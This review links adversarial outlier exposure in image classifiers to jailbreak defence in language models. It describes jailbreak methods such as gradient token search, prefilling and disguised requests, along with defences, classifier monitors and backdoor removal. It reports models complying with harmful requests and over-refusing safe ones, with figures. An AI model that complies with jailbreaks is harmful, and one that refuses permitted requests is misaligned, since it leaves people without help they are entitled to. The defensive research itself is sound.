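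Class features already appear at a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so Augustin and colleagues question whether training should enforce robustness at larger radii, where the network would have to ignore real evidence of another class. That would fit the decline in alignment that Srinivas and colleagues found in their most robust networks.

### What training on outliers adds

RATIO, which attacks both training images and outliers, produced CIFAR-10 counterfactuals about as good as those from adversarial training, even though its radius around the training images was half as large (0.25 against 0.5). The evidence that outliers help is stronger on SVHN. With a radius of 0.25 for both methods, adversarial training gave many distorted images while RATIO gave realistic digits, although the two networks had similar robust accuracy. ACET, which attacks only the outliers, also produced better digits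 than that adversarially trained network, despite its much lower robust accuracy. Robustness around outliers therefore seems to improve the images in a way that robust accuracy doesn't measure. But on Restricted ImageNet, no method was clearly better.

The benefit is clearer when the starting image belongs to no known class. Augustin and colleagues altered web images that the networks had not seen in training, raising the probability of the class each network already rated most likely. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network also generated good class features, but it was often highly confident before any were visible. RATIO's confidence rose more gradually, and mostly after the features had appeared. The team had rescaled each network's logits to make the confidences comparable, so the difference isn't just a general drop in confidence from training on outliers.

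At small radii, this is close to what RATIO trains for, because its loss enforces low confidence within 1.0 of each outlier. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the starting images also came from the same collection as the outliers. The behaviour between 1.0 and 3 is more informative because training did not cover it.

RATIO also fails on some images, where its confidence reaches 100% but no recognisable features appear. Counterfactuals between "car" and "truck" can be uninformative even when the confidence goes from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-100, the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man" often yield meaningless distortions. Augustin and colleagues suspect that the outlier collection is the cause, because it contains many images of people. If so, training pushed the network to be uncertain about the same features it needed for these four classes.

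Augustin and colleagues also compared RATIO with JEM, a joint energy-based model. JEM treats a classifier's logits as negative energies, so one network both labels images and models which images are likely. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model generates by following its own gradients with added noise. On CIFAR-10, a published JEM network had a robust accuracy of 40.5%, 30 points below RATIO with the smaller radius. Its counterfactuals had visible class features but many artefacts. JEM's developers had written that it "does not confidently classify nonsensical images", but Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this. When they used JEM's confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise, the AUROC was 11.8%, so JEM was usually more confident on the noise.

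The researchers judged image quality by eye in all these comparisons. To avoid selecting only good examples, they printed a random 48 of the 70 CIFAR-10 test images that every network misclassified, but they didn't score the images or ask other people to rate them.

### How a discriminator can generate images

A discriminator trained on attacked outliers can generate images too, if the attacks are large enough. Yin, Li and Rohde (2022), in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, trained one without class labels. Its objective is

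$$\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\log D(x)+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\min_{x^*}\log\bigl(1-D(x^*)\bigr)$$

where $x^*$ is the attacked version of the outlier x′. ATD's objective has similar terms, but here the in-distribution images stay clean and the attack on the outliers has no fixed radius. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Take K gradient steps from each outlier to raise the discriminator's output.
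2. Lower the output at the points reached and raise it on real images.
3. Repeat, increasing K from 0 to 25 over the course of training.

An untrained discriminator gives high outputs for many unrealistic images. The attacks find these images, and the training updates lower their outputs. Eventually, changing an outlier to raise the discriminator's output makes it resemble the training images, so the same process generates a picture from a new starting image. A discriminator trained on cat photographs could even turn human faces into cats, although its training had not targeted faces.

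The outliers have to be varied, because the attack can only find peaks uphill from one of them. In a two-dimensional simulation with all the outliers in one corner, false peaks remained elsewhere. For CIFAR-10, using 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers gave better generated images than using CIFAR-100.

In the ideal solution, the discriminator outputs 0.5 on every image that the data distribution can produce and at most 0.5 everywhere else, so it doesn't learn how common each kind of image is. If 90% of the training photographs showed cats and 10% showed dogs, the ideal output would be 0.5 for both.

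Two standard measures allow comparison with other generators on CIFAR-10. The Inception score is higher when generated images are recognisable and varied. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

| Method | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | 7.5 | not reported |
| JEM | 8.76 | 38.4 |
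| Discriminator trained on attacked outliers | 9.10 | 13.2 |
| StyleGAN2, a GAN | 8.99 | 9.9 |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 9.46 | 3.2 |

The discriminator clearly beats JEM, but its FID is about four times that of the diffusion model. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-Based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (Wang et al., 2022) reports an Inception score of 9.61 for a related method that also needs no labels.

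The discriminator loses little robustness as a detector by also generating images. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, its AUROC on attacked CIFAR-100 images was 70.3%, compared with 73.0% for RATIO. On clean CIFAR-100 images, its AUROC was about three points lower than RATIO's.

### One network that classifies and generates

*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this discriminator with a robust classifier. Its method, dual adversarial training (DAT), uses one set of logits for both tasks. The softmax of the logits gives the label, and the discriminator's output is σ(−E(x)), where E(x) is the energy and σ is the logistic function. The loss adds the usual adversarial training loss on labelled images to a discriminator loss on real images and attacked outliers.

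RATIO keeps an attacked outlier within a fixed radius and trains the network to give it equal class probabilities. DAT is similar, but it moves the outlier towards the training data without a fixed radius and then raises its energy, which teaches the network a path from unfamiliar images to realistic ones. The robust classification loss also stabilises training, and DAT does not need the separate gradient penalty that the earlier discriminator needed to learn faces. Without that penalty, the discriminator had begun to separate real images from outliers by a few low-level features.

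*Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) reports an FID of about 9 for DAT on CIFAR-10, down from 13.2 for the discriminator alone. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, DAT matched the image quality of VAR-d16, a model that generates images piece by piece, and beat the diffusion models ADM-G and LDM-4-G. DAT can start its attacks from random noise instead of outliers, but outliers gave the best images.

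EB-JDAT, introduced by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, also combines robust classification with image generation, but by a different method. It finds high-energy perturbed copies of the training images and trains the network to give them nearly the same energy as the originals. Like JEM, it learns to generate images using the model's own samples. Under AutoAttack, it correctly classified 68.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 35.6% of CIFAR-100 images. The team reports that these results are 10.8 and 4.7 points above the best adversarial training methods, and describes its images as competitive with those of the most advanced JEM variants.

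The method grew out of a comparison of energies on CIFAR-10. An attack changed an image's energy by 10.2 on average in an ordinary network, 5.9 in JEM and 1.5 in an adversarially trained network. Their accuracies under attack were 0.1%, 7.3% and 55.1%, respectively. This agrees with *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021), which links the ability to generate images to a smoother energy around real data. But energy differences also depend on the scale of the logits, which adversarial training tends to compress, so a smaller difference may not be what makes a network robust.

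### Do the images explain a decision?

Unlike a heat map of important pixels, a visual counterfactual demonstrably changes the classifier's output. It can also reveal a shortcut the classifier has learned. When Augustin and colleagues altered an image to raise the probability that RATIO's Restricted ImageNet network assigned to "fish", a human figure appeared in it, because training photographs of fish often show the angler holding the catch. This is good reason to suspect that the network partly uses the presence of people to recognise fish.

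RATIO's formula uses the whole allowed radius to make the target class as probable as possible, rather than finding the smallest change that would alter the decision. If the dog photograph gets the label "dog" at a radius of 0.5, the larger eyes that appear at a radius of 3 show what the network associates with dogs, but they weren't necessary to change the label. The changes at the smallest radius where the label switches would be more informative about the original mistake, although they may be too faint to interpret.

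A counterfactual also applies only to the network that produced it. If a hospital uses an ordinary classifier, a realistic counterfactual from a robust one does little to explain the ordinary classifier's decisions, since the two may rely on different features. The noise in the ordinary classifier's own counterfactual is the accurate explanation, because that noise is what changes its decision.

Better image generation can make this problem harder to notice. In JEM and DAT, the logit of class y satisfies

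$$f_y(x)=\log p(y\mid x)-E(x)$$

so a search that raises the logit can do so by making the class more probable or by lowering the energy. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 without changing any class probability. Some of the realistic detail in a counterfactual from such a search may therefore have no effect on the label. RATIO's formula avoids this by maximising the probability itself.

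Yin, Zhang and colleagues report that DAT's counterfactuals are more realistic and fit the target class better than those from networks trained only for robustness. A counterfactual can have both properties without identifying what caused a particular decision. A more direct test would be to plant a known shortcut in the training data, such as a small mark on every photograph of a dog, and check whether the counterfactuals for "dog" add the mark.

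## The same recipe in language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get an answer anyway by changing the wording, an attack known as a jailbreak. Similarly, small changes to an OOD image defeat plain outlier exposure. As in adversarial outlier exposure, developers can defend the model by searching for altered requests that make it comply, then training it to refuse them.

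### How the two problems correspond

| Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|
| Labelled training images | Harmless requests with helpful answers |
| Outliers | Requests the model should refuse |
| Inner attack on the pixels | Search for wordings, or changes to internal activations, that make the model comply |
| Low confidence, or the reject class | Refusal |
| Lower accuracy on clean images | Refusal of harmless requests |

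*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) describes adversarial training in both fields as the same min-max problem, while *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) emphasises the differences. Mazeika and Hendrycks worked on both *HarmBench* and the original outlier exposure paper, but *HarmBench* compares its method only with ordinary adversarial training. Neither *HarmBench* nor *Adversarial Self-Distillation* likens harmful requests to outliers or refusal to low confidence, so those rows of the table are only an analogy.

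Refusal is closer to ATOM's reject class than to a uniform target. A model that refuses doesn't spread its probability evenly over all possible answers, and may give a single refusal sentence a probability near 100%.

### Searching for wordings

In early work, people did much of the searching. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had a language model continue stories by one sentence, and trained a classifier to reject any sentence that injured a character. They then collected failures in three rounds, retraining the classifier after each:

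1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that used gradients to highlight the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the injury score.

With the tool, the average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The team trained every classifier on the same number of examples, so the improvement came from the kind of example, not from extra data. But the researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors did, so the search times may overstate the protection against skilled attackers.

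Training on these failures did not measurably worsen the classifier's performance on ordinary text. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious passages, and the original wrongly rejected 25.5% of harmless passages, compared with 24.5% for the final one. A false alarm rate of 25% is tolerable for a story generator, which can propose another sentence, but not for a chat model that answers questions.

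Mazeika and colleagues automated the search with a method called R2D2. It uses the GCG attack, which follows gradients to choose replacement tokens (words or pieces of words) that make a harmful answer more likely. Finding one attack prompt from scratch takes about 20 minutes on a graphics card, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts and improves a few of them at each training step. The whole training run took 128 card-hours, whereas new searches for eight prompts at each of its 500 steps would have taken about 1,300.

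For an attack prompt x, a harmful answer t and a fixed refusal r, the loss is

$$-\log p(r\mid x)\;-\;\log\bigl(1-p(t\mid x)\bigr)\;+\;L_{\text{harmless}}$$

The first term rewards refusal, much as ATOM's outlier term rewards the reject class. The second penalises the harmful answer directly. The third is the usual training loss on ordinary conversations, which R2D2 does not attack, just as ATOM does not attack its labelled images.

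GCG succeeded on 5.9% of test requests against the R2D2 model and on 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model of similar size. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including those in which another language model writes the prompts. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several different attacks. On MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, while a conventionally trained model from the company that built R2D2's starting model scored 6.5.

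### Perturbing activations instead of words

PGD can't take small steps through text, because nothing lies between one token and the next. But a model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on, are continuous. Latent adversarial training attacks them directly, and Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, point out that researchers had already used it on vision models. Their version works as follows:

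1. Take a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer.
2. Run PGD on the activations at four layers, within an L2 ball at each, to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. Change only the activations at the request's tokens.
3. Update the weights to make the refusal more likely while the perturbation is in place.
4. Train on harmless conversations as well, to preserve ordinary behaviour.

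The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. The last row also includes attacks on the vectors that represent the input tokens, so it doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing deeper layers.

| Training | Model-written prompts (PAIR) | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
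| Refusal training, no inner attack | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| Refusal training with latent attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

Latent attacks also take much less compute than searching over text. On Llama 2, the method needed over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2, and matched or beat it on all but one measure.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent attacks to remove backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that make a model behave harmfully. The defender didn't need to know the trigger. In one model, the average safety score on prompts with the trigger was −6.95 before retraining, −1.27 after ordinary retraining and 2.78 after retraining with latent attacks. On prompts without the trigger, the score was slightly lower with latent attacks (3.92) than with ordinary retraining (4.13).

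### Attacks that training did not include

Later tests were much less favourable to latent adversarial training. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier defences searched thoroughly around each training request but used too few kinds of request. They tested Llama 3 8B with natural-sounding prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate a request to fit a given answer. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), trains on such prompts and adds an inner attack on the input vectors. The table gives attack success rates. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any attack in the test suite succeeded.

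| Training | GCG | Random variations | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Diffusion-written prompts, no inner attack | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Latent adversarial training stops random variations completely but does little against the diffusion-written prompts. Training on those prompts without an inner attack has nearly the opposite effect. Mining and the inner attack complemented each other in a similar way in ATOM's ablation.

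The choice of training prompts matters as much for language models as the choice of outliers does for images. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful request, then trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts per request and another on the 16 least effective. At equal helpfulness, the model trained on the most effective prompts resisted 78% of attacks written by a diffusion model, while the other resisted 39%. Training on just one effective prompt per request gave 46% resistance, which was still better than training on 16 ineffective ones.

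Even DAT's results depend on who runs the attack. Hu and colleagues reported that PAIR, the attack with model-written prompts, succeeded on 8% of requests against their Llama model and 0% against their Qwen2.5 14B model. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the released models, PAIR succeeded on 38% and 35%. They warn that PAIR's results depend on its implementation and search budget. A low success rate may only mean that the search was weak, as with ACET.

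Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found a failure that has no counterpart in image classifiers, which produce their whole output at once. A language model writes one token at a time, and training on a fixed refusal mainly teaches it how to begin. DAT's Qwen model gave the same answer in 99.66% of 100,000 responses to plain harmful requests. But when the researchers supplied eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model no longer refused directly. It usually broke off or repeated itself, and sometimes it complied.

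Adversarial self-distillation (ASD) trains the model to recover partway through an answer. One copy of the model is given the attacked request and generates an answer. A frozen copy is given the original request, which it would normally refuse, and computes next-token probabilities at every point in that answer. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the frozen copy's. The method therefore relies on a model that already refuses the original request, or does so when given an extra instruction.

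### Separate classifiers trained on generated attacks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses separate classifiers to monitor requests and answers, much as an in/out discriminator monitors images. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Language models use the list to write harmless and harmful examples, which the researchers then vary by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. Another model writes new attacks. As described, this process doesn't search for the current classifier's worst errors at each training step, so it is closer to outlier exposure with diverse outliers than to adversarial outlier exposure.

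The classifiers still generalised to attacks outside their training data. The success rate of jailbreaks using techniques left out of the data augmentation fell from 86% to below 5%. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of paid attempts to break an earlier prototype, no submission got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in enough detail, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms partly by describing many more permitted topics.

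In further testing, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in this design too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attacks that scatter a request through harmless text or disguise the answer so that it looks innocent by itself. They responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with its request. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 to the new one. These counts are small, and if both designs were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time.

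The final system first screens every conversation with a lightweight classifier that uses the model's activations, then sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. It flagged 0.05% of production traffic and, according to Anthropic, adds about 1% to the compute used. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions, though experts working outside the paid programme had found such attacks on an intermediate version.

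### Refusal of harmless requests

XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared how often models complied with these prompts and how often any attack in their main test suite succeeded:

| Model and training | Any attack succeeds | Complies with safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 96% | 52.8% |
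| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, ASD | 8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ASD | 14% | 31.2% |

All these defences make the models refuse many more safe prompts. This problem doesn't show up in general knowledge tests. ASD lowered Llama's accuracy by only half a point on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects.

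The choice of harmless requests matters just as much. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of harmful ones, but only 52.8% of those in XSTest. They also counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, which can miss indirect refusals.

XSTest contains only difficult cases, so these losses, though much larger, are not directly comparable to the drop of at most about twelve points in clean image accuracy. Its closest image equivalent would be a set of familiar images chosen because they look like outliers. The 0.38-point rise in refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic is a better comparison with clean accuracy.

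Superficial features of the prompt seem to cause many wrong refusals. ASD raised the Qwen model's refusal rate from 4% to 64% on figurative language and from 8% to 68% on words with two meanings, such as "kill" applied to a computer process. *CHASE* (2026) trained a model on attacks found by reinforcement learning. The model became robust to other kinds of attack but complied with only 24% of XSTest's figurative prompts. The paper suggests that the model learned to distrust fiction and role-play because so many jailbreaks use them. RATIO may have had a similar problem with the CIFAR-100 classes that depict people.

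Including harmless requests in training makes the model less likely to refuse them. In a one-round test of ASD on Llama, the model complied with 75.6% of XSTest requests when training also kept its answers to ordinary requests close to its original ones. Without that constraint, it complied with none. This blanket refusal resembles the collapse to uniform outputs in ACET training.

A high refusal rate doesn't make a model safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests (0.26% to 40.70%) and how often they complied with harmful ones. The model that refused the most harmless requests still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. These models differ in many ways besides refusal training, so the result doesn't mean that a developer can make a given model more robust without making it refuse more harmless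 requests.

Moving a single classifier's threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks. Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution, calling them a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and a less capable model answered them instead. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these substitutions by about 85%. Better training data can therefore reduce false alarms without simply loosening the threshold, although Anthropic published no corresponding figure for missed attacks.

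### Where the comparison fails

The perturbation budget has no good equivalent in text. Changing every pixel of a mailbox photograph by 8/255 leaves a picture of a mailbox, so the correct output stays the same. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while translating the sentence changes every word and preserves the meaning. Ziegler and colleagues therefore had people check whether each rewritten passage still described an injury.

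Latent attacks perturb a model's activations, so they can again search within a ball, but the ball's radius has no clear meaning. Sheshadri and colleagues chose a radius by trying several values, while Hu and colleagues limited only the number of attack steps. Some perturbed activations may also be impossible to produce with any prompt a user could type.

Attackers face one practical limit, because disguising a request can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that on a set of difficult science questions, one disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49.0%. The loss varies too much between disguises to treat as a constant, and someone may find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

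Researchers have no agreed set of allowed changes to text, so they can't define a worst case as they do for images. Mazeika and colleagues describe the attacker's task as finding any input that produces a harmful answer. Training is then meant to restrict what the model will write, rather than to keep its output stable when an input changes slightly. Measured attack success rates apply only to the attacks tried.

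The most basic difference is that harmful requests don't form a separate distribution. A CIFAR-10 detector should reject an image that shows none of the ten classes, regardless of who sends it or why. A language model may receive the same request from a security engineer who needs encryption code and from a criminal writing ransomware. Mazeika and colleagues removed as many of these ambiguous cases from their benchmark as they could, so the correct response is clearer there than it often is in real use.

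*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) treats over-refusal as a problem of resolving ambiguity, and trains models to consider a harmful interpretation without letting it determine the answer. But the text of a request may not contain enough information to show which interpretation is right. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic still blocks professional questions of this kind on Fable 5 and plans to give researchers access through a separate programme for trusted users.
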